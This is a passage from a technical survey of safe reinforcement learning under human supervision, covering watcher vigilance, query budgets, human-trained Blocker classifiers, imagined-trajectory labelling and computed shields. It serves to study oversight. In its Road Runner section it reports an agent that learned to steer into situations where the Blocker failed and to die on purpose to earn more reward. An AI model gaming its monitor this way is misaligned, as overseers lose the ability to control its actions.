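People are not very good at watching for rare events. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of experiments on this, starting with those the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948. Mackworth found a clear drop in detections after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the drop, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* notes that later experiments found a decline within as little as five minutes on some tasks.

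Researchers still disagree about the cause. The watcher may become worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal, or stop paying attention for a while.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which making targets rarer was enough to raise the share that people missed from 10% to between 30% and 40%. In the paper's own analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, people leaned strongly towards answering "absent" when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. The smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, so the true effect could be weaker than the average suggests.

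Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays, and asked them at intervals whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between the two conditions.

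These were mostly experiments with pictures on a screen, but they suggest that as a learning agent improves and its dangerous actions become rarer, its supervisor will probably miss a larger share of those that remain. Feedback doesn't reliably prevent this. It helped in Mackworth's experiments, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial was associated with a stronger bias towards answering "absent", perhaps because nearly all of it confirmed that nothing had been there.

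A supervisor who only answers questions doesn't have to watch the machine, but may still give wrong answers, especially after seeing what it proposes. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds with advice from an AI system. As the experimenters lowered the system's accuracy in four stages, from 90% to 0%, the participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

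Half of the participants gave their own judgement before they saw the advice. The accuracy of these first judgements did not fall significantly, but many of these participants then changed their answers, and the group's final accuracy in the last stage was only 52%. This suggests that an agent should ask "what would you do here?" without revealing its own plan, rather than "may I do this?". The experiment did not test this on learning agents.

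*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) found a narrower effect in a study of 1,339 teachers. Each teacher saw a piece of schoolwork with every answer marked right or wrong, a score that was three points too high or too low, and a label attributing the score to an AI system or a colleague. When the score was too low, the error remaining after the teacher's correction was 22% larger with the AI label than with the colleague label. When the score was too high, the label made no significant difference. But even when a score that was too low was attributed to a colleague, the teachers left an average error of about 1.4 of the 3 points.

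### Where the supervisor can act

An agent receives states and rewards and sends out actions. Abel and colleagues put a program between the agent and the environment so that a person can change any of these three signals. This gives seven combinations, from one signal to all three.

Their example of acting on the *action* is a grid with pits of lava. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the program blocks the action, leaves the agent in the same square and gives it a reward of −200 or worse, so the agent becomes less likely to try again. A person can act on the *state* by letting the agent train in a simulator until it seems ready, or by choosing which features of the world it sees. Acting on the *reward* means scoring what the agent does. The score comes after the action, so it can discourage a second accident but can't prevent the first.

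A supervisor can choose which actions to block without knowing their exact values. Suppose the supervisor's estimate of every action's long-run value is correct to within $\beta$, and the program blocks any action whose estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the highest estimate in that state. The best action is never blocked, because its estimate is at most $\beta$ too low and any other action's is at most $\beta$ too high. Every permitted action is at most $4\beta$ worse than the best one, because its estimate can be up to $2\beta$ lower and errors in the two estimates can add another $2\beta$.

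If a catastrophe carries a penalty of 200, estimates accurate to within 49 are good enough to block it. The same estimates would be little help in choosing between two delivery routes. The proof also covers only one action at a time, and a long series of permitted mistakes can add up to a larger loss.

Abel and colleagues tested blocking in a simple video game, where exceeding a speed limit counted as the catastrophe. After 400,000 actions, an unprotected agent performed almost as well as a protected one, but its total return over the period was about five times worse. A program did the blocking because a person would have slowed training too much. At one action per second, a human supervisor would have had to watch for 111 hours.

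### A cap, a falling rate or a price

A budget can take several forms even after the designer has settled on a unit.

A *hard cap* allows at most $B$ queries, or $B$ units of burden. *LazyDAgger* aims to imitate the supervisor as closely as possible while keeping the expected burden below a threshold. This caps the average, so the burden on a given day could still exceed the threshold. *ThriftyDAgger*, from the same group, says that such a constraint is difficult to enforce directly, and sets a target share of time steps, 1% in the experiments, at which the robot may call for help.

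A budget set as a constant share of steps never runs out, so at 1% a robot that acts once per second would make 864 calls a day for as long as it operates. Hoque and colleagues' robot also exceeded its target, because it called when either of two tests raised an alarm and they set each test separately to about 1%. The tests led to calls at 1.15% and 0.79% of steps, or 1.94% together, nearly twice the target.

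Theorists often require the share of steps with a query to fall to zero as the run gets longer. The total number of queries can still grow without bound.

The third form is a *price per query*. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that sees its reward only if it pays a cost $c$. In their simplest case, the agent chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards don't change, and its regret over $n$ steps is

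$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\mu^{*}-R_t+c\,Q_t\right)\right]$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option, $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent pays to see it and 0 otherwise.

The agent should make an observation whenever it expects the information to be worth more than the cost $c$, but the information's value is hard to calculate. One more observation seldom changes which option looks best, so an agent that considers only the next observation will often judge it worthless and stop too soon. Krueger and colleagues propose a heuristic that estimates how many observations in a row it would take to change which option looks best. The agent keeps observing as long as the total cost of these observations is below a set multiple of the loss it expects from committing to the option that currently looks best.

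The best strategy in this problem is to ask for a while and then stop for good. Once a query isn't worth making, later ones won't be either, because an agent that skips a query reaches the next step with the same knowledge and less time to use an answer. In problems with changing states, some questions are never worth asking. For example, the opening position in chess occurs in every game whatever the player does, so the player gains nothing by asking for its reward.

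A penalty for each query can also make the query rate fall over time. Krueger and colleagues report that, for the best algorithms, the worst-case regret in their simplest problem grows in proportion to $n^{2/3}$ over $n$ steps. Each query adds $c$ to the regret, so the number of queries can't grow faster than that. Leaving out constants, this allows 100 queries in a thousand steps and 10,000 in a million. The share of steps with a query falls from 10% to 1%, but the number of queries rises a hundredfold and may exceed what a supervisor with fixed working hours can answer.

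The model fits safe exploration badly in two ways. The agent can query an action's reward only after taking it, so the answer can't prevent harm from that action. The query cost is also the same at every step, although Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a person "on-call" has a cost even if the agent asks nothing. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) continued this work by relating it to planning problems in which the agent's beliefs form part of the state.

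### The joint problem and its shadow prices

The work on supervisor burden has no separate limit on risk, and the constrained methods of the previous section have no limit on human effort. A designer who wants both faces the problem

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{\pi}(\text{catastrophe by step }T)\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad N_T\le B$$

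where $N_T$ is the number of queries up to step $T$. The policy $\pi$ now covers the choice of when to ask as well as what to do.

Let $V(\delta,B)$ be the highest reward any policy can reach with risk limit $\delta$ and a budget of $B$ queries. The *shadow price* of a limit is the reward gained by relaxing it slightly. For queries it is $V(\delta,B+1)-V(\delta,B)$, and for risk it is the slope of $V$ as $\delta$ increases. A limit that doesn't restrict the best policy has a shadow price of zero.

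The Lagrangian method tries to find such a price by adjusting the penalty weight $\lambda$ through trial and error. In the stairwell example, the short route earned 10 more than the detour and cost 30 more. Raising the cost limit by 1 would let the robot take the short route in one more episode out of thirty, for an average gain of $10/30=1/3$. At $\lambda=1/3$ the two routes are equally attractive, and the robot kept switching between them because its $\lambda$ kept crossing that value.

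### A robot that meets 100 kinds of situation

A small example shows how the two limits interact. A delivery robot meets 100 equally common kinds of situation and can tell them apart. Each kind has a 2% chance of being hazardous, independently of the others, and the robot doesn't know which ones are. The first time it meets each kind, it has three choices.

- It can ask. One correct answer settles that kind for good.
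- It can act unaided. Its first choice is wrong half the time. A wrong choice is a catastrophe in a hazardous kind and costs almost nothing in a harmless one. If nothing bad happens, the robot repeats the same choice in future or corrects it at leisure.
- It can abstain, now and whenever the kind comes up again. This is always safe but earns nothing.

Each kind that the robot handles contributes 1% of the possible reward. Trying a kind unaided carries a $0.02\times 0.5=1\%$ risk of catastrophe. If the robot never queries or abstains, the total risk is $1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$.

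Under a 5% risk limit, the robot can act without asking in at most five kinds, since $1-0.99^5\approx 4.9\%$ and a sixth would raise the risk to 5.9%. To act in the other 95, it must ask first. If it has only 50 queries, it must abstain in 45 kinds and lose 45% of the reward. The same calculation for other limits gives the following.

| Risk limit | Kinds tried unaided | Queries needed for full reward | Reward with only 50 queries |
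|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 51% |
| 5% | 5 | 95 | 55% |
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 60% |
| 20% | 22 | 78 | 72% |
| 40% | 50 | 50 | 100% |

A robot needs more help to meet a stricter risk limit. If it can't get that help, it has to abstain more often and give up reward. It can meet the limit this way only because abstaining is safe. If standing still were dangerous, a robot with 50 queries might have no way to meet the 5% limit.

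With a 5% limit and 50 queries, the shadow price of a query is 1% of the reward, because one more answer lets the robot act in one more kind instead of abstaining. Acting unaided in one more kind would add the same 1% and about one percentage point of risk. An extra query therefore adds about as much reward as allowing an extra percentage point of risk. The shadow price stays at 1% up to the 95th query and then drops to zero.

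The first 95 queries are equally valuable if the robot asks them at the start, but they lose value with delay. Over 10,000 situations, each kind comes up about 100 times. If the robot gets an answer the first time it meets a kind, it can earn the reward about 100 times, but if it abstains 50 times first, it can earn the reward only about 50 times. Krueger and colleagues make this argument about shrinking horizons, and it holds only if the run ends or the agent values early reward more.

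If some kinds are more common than others, it also matters which ones the robot asks about. Suppose ten kinds make up half of all situations and the other ninety share the rest equally. A robot that knows this would cover the ten common kinds first, since each is worth 5% of the reward and each of the others only about 0.6%. With the same 50 queries and five unaided attempts, it would then earn 75% of the reward, up from 55%.

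### Detectors, watchers and wrong answers

On average, two of the 100 kinds are hazardous, so most of the 95 queries concern harmless ones. A perfect hazard detector would cut the number of queries to about two. Suppose instead that the detector misses one hazardous kind in ten, and the robot tries every kind that the detector doesn't flag. The risk per kind is then $0.02\times 0.1\times 0.5=0.1\%$, and the total risk is $1-0.999^{100}\approx 9.5\%$, almost double the 5% limit.

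The robot can get back under the limit by trusting the detector for only 51 kinds and asking about the other 49. With the occasional flagged kind, that comes to about 50 queries on average, down from the original 95. A detector that misses only one hazardous kind in twenty would meet the limit on its own, at 4.9%, with about two queries for the kinds it flags. Halving the miss rate thus saves about 48 queries. If the detector also raised false alarms on a tenth of the harmless kinds, the robot would make about ten more queries.

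A human watcher can replace the detector. Suppose the robot tries all 100 kinds unaided while someone stands ready to block a wrong choice in a hazardous one. If the watcher misses 30% of such choices, the lower end of the range that Caruso and colleagues cite for rare targets, the total risk is $1-0.997^{100}\approx 26\%$. The expected number of interventions is only 0.7, far fewer than the 95 queries, but the watcher has to keep looking until every kind has come up once. That takes about 519 situations on average if the kinds arrive at random.

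The assumption that answers are always correct is just as important. Suppose the supervisor gives a wrong answer in one out of ten hazardous kinds, and the robot follows it into a catastrophe. Then even a robot that asks about all 100 kinds runs a risk of $1-0.998^{100}\approx 18\%$. First-time queries alone cannot reduce this to 5%, so the robot would have to abstain in most kinds or get second opinions. Without either measure, it would meet the limit only if the supervisor were wrong in at most about 2.6% of hazardous kinds.

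The 63% figure depends on the hazards being independent. If one hidden fault, such as a failing brake, had a 2% probability of making all 100 kinds hazardous, each kind alone would still carry a 1% risk, but the total risk without any queries would be only about 2%. The figure of 95 queries depends on each answer covering a single kind. If the kinds fell into ten groups of ten similar ones, and the robot could safely apply one answer to a whole group, ten queries would cover all 100 kinds.

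## Human blocking of actions and classifiers that take over

A person who blocks a robot's dangerous actions has to keep watching until every kind of danger has come up. But each decision to block or allow an action is a labelled example, and a classifier trained on enough examples could take over from the person. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Trial without Error* with deep reinforcement learning agents, which use neural networks to choose their actions. They called the scheme human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL).

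*Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) describes an earlier proposal by Hilleli and El-Yaniv, in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a policy learned from human demonstrations. Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time their classifier needs, and the amount was discouragingly large for anything harder than a simple video game. Several later methods try to reduce it.

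### From human decisions to a Blocker

HIRL works as follows.

1. The agent proposes an action, and a person sees the proposal before it reaches the environment.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a large penalty in place of its usual reward. Otherwise the action goes ahead.
3. A program records the state, the proposed action and the person's decision.
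4. The designers train a classifier, the *Blocker*, to predict these decisions, and test it on records that they kept out of the training.
5. Once the Blocker does well on the test, the person leaves. The Blocker then checks every proposed action for as long as the agent runs.

The Blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks the action if its score is above a threshold. Letting a catastrophic action through is much worse than losing some reward to a false alarm. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it only until the agent can learn its task.

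In the experiments, the Blocker did not learn which safe action to substitute. Either the person specified a substitute in advance, or the agent had to choose again. The scheme also needs an environment slow enough for a person to react, so the experimenters slowed the games while someone was watching.

### Results in three Atari games

Video games contain no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues chose an event in each game to count as one. The agent must not move its paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shoot its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, or lose a life on the first level of Road Runner. Saunders and Sastry watched the agent themselves for about 4.5 hours, and the Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours.

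Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner the rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames. The unsupervised figure for Pong is less alarming than it looks, because the ordinary game gives an agent no reason to avoid the bottom of the screen.

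All of these catastrophes were *locally avoidable*, meaning that someone could prevent them by changing the action just before they would happen. For example, a Pong paddle at the edge of the forbidden zone can move up. Losing a point in Pong is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Saunders and colleagues chose locally avoidable catastrophes so that the supervisor would need no skill at the game.

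The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained on. It stopped every catastrophe by agents with other designs, and by an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In a simple case like this, a designer could use human supervision once and then reuse the Blocker for many training runs.

### Why a penalty alone did not work

Saunders and colleagues compared HIRL with agents that were penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could get in an episode, so an agent could not gain overall by causing a catastrophe. The Space Invaders agent could not be given such a large penalty because its algorithm cut every reward to +1 or −1. The penalized agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but their catastrophe rate did not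 appear to approach zero in any of the games.

The likely reason is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once an agent stays out of the forbidden zone, its recent experience no longer includes penalties. Further training on the rest of the game can then change how the network responds near the zone, until the agent enters it again and has to relearn to avoid it.

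To check this explanation, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a Pong agent attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker stopped every attempt. They varied whether the agent chose actions at random according to its policy's probabilities or always took the most probable one, and whether it kept learning.

| Choice of action | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
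| Random | On | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Most probable | On | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Random | Off | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Most probable | Off | 0 (0) |

While learning was on, the rate of catastrophic actions was higher when the agent always took the most probable action than when it chose actions at random according to their probabilities, so randomness was not the main cause. Switching learning off reduced the rate under both ways of choosing actions. In an agent that had already mastered Pong, the probability of a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. An agent that must keep learning therefore needs a Blocker that stays on.

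### Situations that the Blocker misjudged

Deaths were rare early in training with the first Blocker for Road Runner, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent could earn more on the first level than on the second, and dying at the right moment let it repeat the first. Its exploration eventually led it into situations unlike those in the Blocker's training data, where the Blocker failed to stop fatal actions. Each of these failures brought extra reward, so the agent learned to return to those situations.

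A Blocker's errors are more dangerous than those of an ordinary classifier because the learning agent chooses the situations that the Blocker has to judge, whereas a classifier that sorts photographs doesn't change which photographs people take. If the agent earns reward when the Blocker fails to stop a harmful action, training makes that failure more frequent.

Saunders and colleagues rechecked their 20,000 training frames and found mistakes in the labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the Blocker, and the average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Apparently, a small number of human errors had caused most of the deaths. The team also suggests further rounds of human oversight as the agent's behaviour changes, which would use more of the supervision budget.

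### The price of an example of danger

The person has to look at every observation, including the harmless ones, so the total human time is the time per label multiplied by the number of observations. Saunders and colleagues split the number of observations into two factors:

$$C = t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples needed to train the Blocker, and $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophic observation.

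In Pong, a human took 0.8 seconds to label each observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples. The total labeling time is $0.8\times166\times120\approx15{,}900$ seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

$\rho$ was as low as 166 only because the untrained agent kept trying to move its paddle into the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. With an agent this careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples to train the classifier would have taken $0.8\times100{,}000\times120=9.6$ million seconds, which is about 110 days of watching around the clock, or more than a year of 40-hour weeks.

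The human time needed to collect each example of danger rises from about two minutes to 22 hours as the agent becomes safer. A designer would normally want to start with a careful agent, perhaps one trained in a similar environment, but the Blocker then takes much more human time to train. The labels may also be less accurate, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare.

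Saunders and colleagues also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the character can die by walking off a ledge. Agents at the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and watching that many would take a person at least a year. The researchers concluded that their implementation would not scale to such games, let alone to more varied environments.

### How many tests it takes to trust a Blocker

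These figures cover training the Blocker but not finding out how reliable it is. Suppose it misses a fraction $p$ of catastrophic actions, and someone tests it on $n$ independent examples. The chance that it catches them all is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs a run without misses that is long enough to satisfy

$$0.999^{\,n}\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 3{,}000$$

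At Pong's rates, collecting 3,000 catastrophic examples would take $0.8\times166\times3{,}000$ seconds, or about 111 hours, which is 25 times as long as collecting the training examples. With the careful agent it would take more than seven years. If the Blocker missed even one example, the number needed would rise to about 4,700. Even if all 120 examples from the Pong experiment had been test cases and the Blocker had missed none, they would have ruled out only miss rates above about 2.5%.

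If the Blocker misses 1 in 1,000 attempted catastrophes, the rate at which catastrophes occur depends on how often the agent attempts them. The trained Pong agent attempted one about every 100,000 frames, so one would get past the Blocker about every 100 million frames. With an untrained agent that attempted one every 166 frames, one would get past every 166,000 frames.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble what the agent will do later. In Road Runner they did not, because the agent's later behaviour was concentrated where the Blocker failed. Consecutive frames are also not independent tests, so fifty frames of a paddle drifting towards the same spot are closer to one test than to fifty. For both reasons, 3,000 is better read as a minimum.

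### Looking ahead before acting

A Blocker that evaluates only the next action intervenes too late if the agent needs time to stop. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the agent a learned model of its environment. Before each action, a program uses the model to simulate the next few steps, and a group of Blockers estimates the probability of a catastrophe in each simulated state. If the estimate is too high at any step, a planner takes over and picks a safer action.

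In one simulated task, a puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In the easy version it can stop immediately, but in the hard version it needs about a dozen steps to stop from full speed. HIRL prevented catastrophes only in the easy version, while the new method nearly eliminated them in both. The designer of the new method has to know the task well enough to decide how far ahead to simulate, because if the simulation is too short, the warning still comes too late.

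Human oversight lasted about three hours for the puck and for a robot arm, and about five hours for a four-legged walker, at roughly 0.1 seconds per label. Xu and colleagues kept it this short by making danger more common. They withheld the penalty for catastrophes so that the agent would not quickly learn to avoid the obstacle, and they started some episodes right next to it. Both measures lower $\rho$ and are harmless in a simulator, but they would bring a real robot to the edge of the stairs much more often, with only the supervisor's attention to prevent a fall.

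Other programs, called shields, compute which actions to allow from a model of the hazards and don't need to learn from human decisions.

### Labelling imagined danger

A person can also label dangerous behaviour without the agent having to carry it out. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) present a method for this, called ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. A program learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour, then uses it to generate short sequences of behaviour, called trajectories. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and these labels train a second model to predict reward. The agent acts in the real environment only once the person is satisfied with the reward predictions.

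The program doesn't make up trajectories at random. It looks for a trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how useful a label would be, $p$ is the probability of the trajectory under the learned model, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of $J$ in turn:

- high uncertainty, measured by disagreement among several reward models, so that the label is likely to change the predictions;
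- high predicted reward, so that the person can correct the model where it mistakes bad behaviour for good;
- low predicted reward, which produces examples of danger that would be rare in normal operation;
- difference from everything labelled so far.

The low-reward queries make it easier to get rare examples of danger, because the program can generate them on demand. In a simulated car race, leaving out these queries hurt performance more than leaving out any other type.

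In a navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a square and then had to start from the opposite corner, close to a trap. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and the agent never entered the trap. Methods that got feedback only on states the agent had visited didn't learn about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. However, the task favoured ReQueST, because the training area kept the other methods' agents away from the trap, while ReQueST could get feedback on any position on the map. When Reddy and colleagues tested the agents from the original starting corner, ReQueST did no better than the other methods.

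The users in these experiments were programs that always gave the correct label. For the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues also wrote the model of the environment by hand. In the car race, their method learned the model from random driving, which can itself be unsafe. They argue that designers would need to take this risk only once, because one model can serve many tasks, and that safe demonstrations by people could replace the random behaviour.

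### ReQueST with real people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested that suggestion in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent saw a simulated 3D arena from a first-person view and had to collect three apples, one behind a gate. One version of the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, with instructions not to fall. Their 15,000 recordings trained a model that predicts what the agent would see next. A contractor then watched 700 short clips generated by the model and drew a curve for each, high where the agent approached an apple and lowest where it came close to the edge. Exploring took 160 person-hours and drawing the curves took 10, so ReQueST had moved most of the human work from labelling danger to demonstrating safe behaviour.

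A standard reinforcement learning agent learned to collect all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, and the contractors caused all of them by mistake. Rahtz and colleagues had not tried very hard to prevent these mistakes, and think that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. When they removed every recording with a fall and repeated the whole procedure, the finished agent was about as safe as before, even though it had learned without any data on what happens beyond the edge.

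The agent was less capable, though, and collected two apples on average. The imagined clips were often blurred, and apples could flicker in and out of view. Planning was also far too slow for a moving robot, since an episode with about 15 seconds of play took 15 minutes to compute on 50 machines. The researchers chose the reward model's settings based on how well the agent did in the "real" arena, and they acknowledge that nobody could do this where falls cause real damage.

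The method also needs warning signs that a person can recognise. A contractor can mark positions near an edge as bad before the agent falls. But a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until it lets go, so there is no "almost dropped" state to mark. Rahtz and colleagues suggest a model could learn about falling cups from plastic ones.

### Asking before an unfamiliar step

*PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) avoids real danger in another way, by having the agent show the supervisor two possible actions before taking either. The supervisor picks one, accepts both or rejects both. The agent asks less often as its surroundings become familiar. If it has asked $f$ times in similar surroundings, it asks again with probability $q^f$, where the designer chooses $q$ between 0 and 1. It always asks the first time, because $q^0=1$. After three queries, the probability is 12.5% with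 $q=0.5$ and 97% with $q=0.99$.

In familiar surroundings the agent acts alone and sometimes records a clip. The supervisor later compares pairs of clips, and the agent trains its policy directly to predict which actions the supervisor prefers. The agent doesn't have to try a dangerous action repeatedly to find out how much reward it brings.

Frye and Feige tested this on the island task from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where falling into the water counts as a death. The table gives averages over 1,000 training runs, each ending when the agent had learned the best policy.

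| Method | Deaths in training | Queries before acting | Queries about recorded clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 2,300 | none | none |
| Feedback on clips only | 47 | none | 51 |
| Parenting, $q=0.5$ | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, $q=0.99$ | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The agent that received feedback only on clips and the most cautious agent made almost the same number of queries. The first died 47 times, while the most cautious agent died less than once on average because it queried before acting. Raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.99 took 18 more queries and prevented about 14 deaths.

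Fifty queries were enough because the island is tiny and the agent compared only the four squares next to it. The same surroundings recurred often, so one answer covered many visits. A robot in a building would almost never see exactly the same scene twice, so it would need a measure of similarity, for which Frye and Feige suggest a neural network. If that network wrongly classified a scene as familiar, the robot might not query the supervisor. The supervisor in their experiment was a program that gave perfect answers, and they say the method still needs tests with real people in more complicated environments.

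An agent trained only to follow a supervisor's preferences could end up no better than the supervisor. Frye and Feige address this with *maturation*, which lengthens the clips as training goes on. A supervisor may not see why one step is good, but can recognise the benefit when the clip also shows the next few steps. In a plant-watering task, the supervisor's own strategy yielded about two waterings per episode. After training with clips of one, two, three and four steps, the agent came close to the maximum, which was above five. This took 1,000 queries for each clip length, many times more than the island task required.

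### Interventions on real robots

Newer work on human intervention has moved to physical robots, and it often uses interventions mainly to improve the robot's performance, whereas HIRL uses them to mark actions as forbidden. In HIL-SERL, a current method for training robot arms, an operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the corrections become training data for the task. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses interventions to shape the policy's updates directly, without treating them as demonstrations.

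In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) automate most of the operator's job. A learned program decides whether to let the robot's own policy act, steer the arm back towards a demonstrated path, or run a routine written for the task. Each call for assistance carries a small penalty. The program also has to let the robot act alone from time to time, because otherwise it could keep helping a robot that no longer needs help.

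HIL-SERL and *UniIntervene++* were each used to train a real robot arm on five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. With HIL-SERL, the human intervention rate was 54% and the robot succeeded in 84% of attempts. With *UniIntervene++*, the intervention rate was 0.8% and the success rate was 90%.

This is a much harder setting than Atari, and the reduction in interventions is large. But a person still has to be ready to override the robot, so the 0.8% is a poor guide to how long someone must watch. The program also learns which form of control earns more reward, not which actions people consider catastrophic. Lin and colleagues judge it by task success and human interventions, neither of which measures the share of dangerous actions it would miss.

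## Shields that compute which actions are allowed

A *shield* is a computed rule that specifies which actions the agent may take in each state. Unlike a Blocker, a shield also covers situations that nobody has seen, as long as the model used to compute it is accurate for them.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues took the idea of a shield from earlier work on programs that enforce safety rules while a system runs, and adapted it for learning agents.

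### Working backwards from the stairs

Building a shield takes four steps.

1. People write down a safety rule. Alshiekh and colleagues use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. A rule can concern a single moment (a water tank never drops below one litre) or a stretch of time (a valve that opens stays open for at least three seconds).
2. People build a model that lists the states and where each action can lead.
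3. A program finds the states from which the agent can keep the rule forever. It starts with every state that doesn't break the rule, removes each state in which every action could lead out of the set, and repeats this until no more states drop out.
4. In each remaining state, the shield permits the actions that cannot lead out of the set.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the third step with a car that has to slow down long before it reaches a cliff. The delivery robot has the same problem near the stairwell. Suppose it can move up to three squares per step, and braking lowers its speed by one before it moves. At speed 2 and one square from the stairwell, it falls even if it brakes, so the program removes that state in the first round. At speed 3 and three squares away, braking takes it to speed 2 and one square away, which the program has already removed, so the program removes this state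 too in the second round. A robot at speed 3 therefore has to be at least four squares from the stairwell.

The worst-case calculation treats the environment as an opponent in a game. If a wet floor can make the robot slide one extra square on any move, the program assumes it will slide whenever that would do the most damage. The smallest safe distance at speed 3 then rises from four squares to six. The guarantee holds no matter when or how often the robot slides, because the calculation ignores how likely a slide is.

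The model needs only the details that matter for the rule. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds shields for a version of Pacman with 28 free squares, each of which may hold a coin. The coins can be arranged in up to $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, ways for every placement of Pacman and the ghost. Coins don't affect whether the ghost catches Pacman, so the researchers left them out, which reduced the model to 4,624 states.

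### Masking or replacing an action

A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a pre-shield works only with learning algorithms that can restrict themselves to a list. A post-shield works with any algorithm, but it can bias the learning, because the result the agent observes comes from an action it didn't choose. The designer must also choose the replacement, which could be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the permitted action the agent rates highest.

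Alshiekh and colleagues require *minimum interference* as well as safety, so the shield may forbid an action only if it could lead the agent to break the rule. A worst-case shield can meet both requirements, which leaves the agent free to search for the best policy among all those certain to obey the rule. The shield stays on after training, so the agent never has to learn the rule.

### Allowing a small risk

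A worst-case shield forbids an action that has even a one-in-a-million chance of leading to harm, if the agent has any alternative. Where small risks are everywhere, this can rule out most of what the agent might usefully do. A probabilistic shield accepts some risk. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{\min}(s')$$

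where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$, and $V_{\min}(s')$ is the probability of breaking the rule from there if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a limit $\delta$. If every action is above the limit, it permits only the least risky ones.

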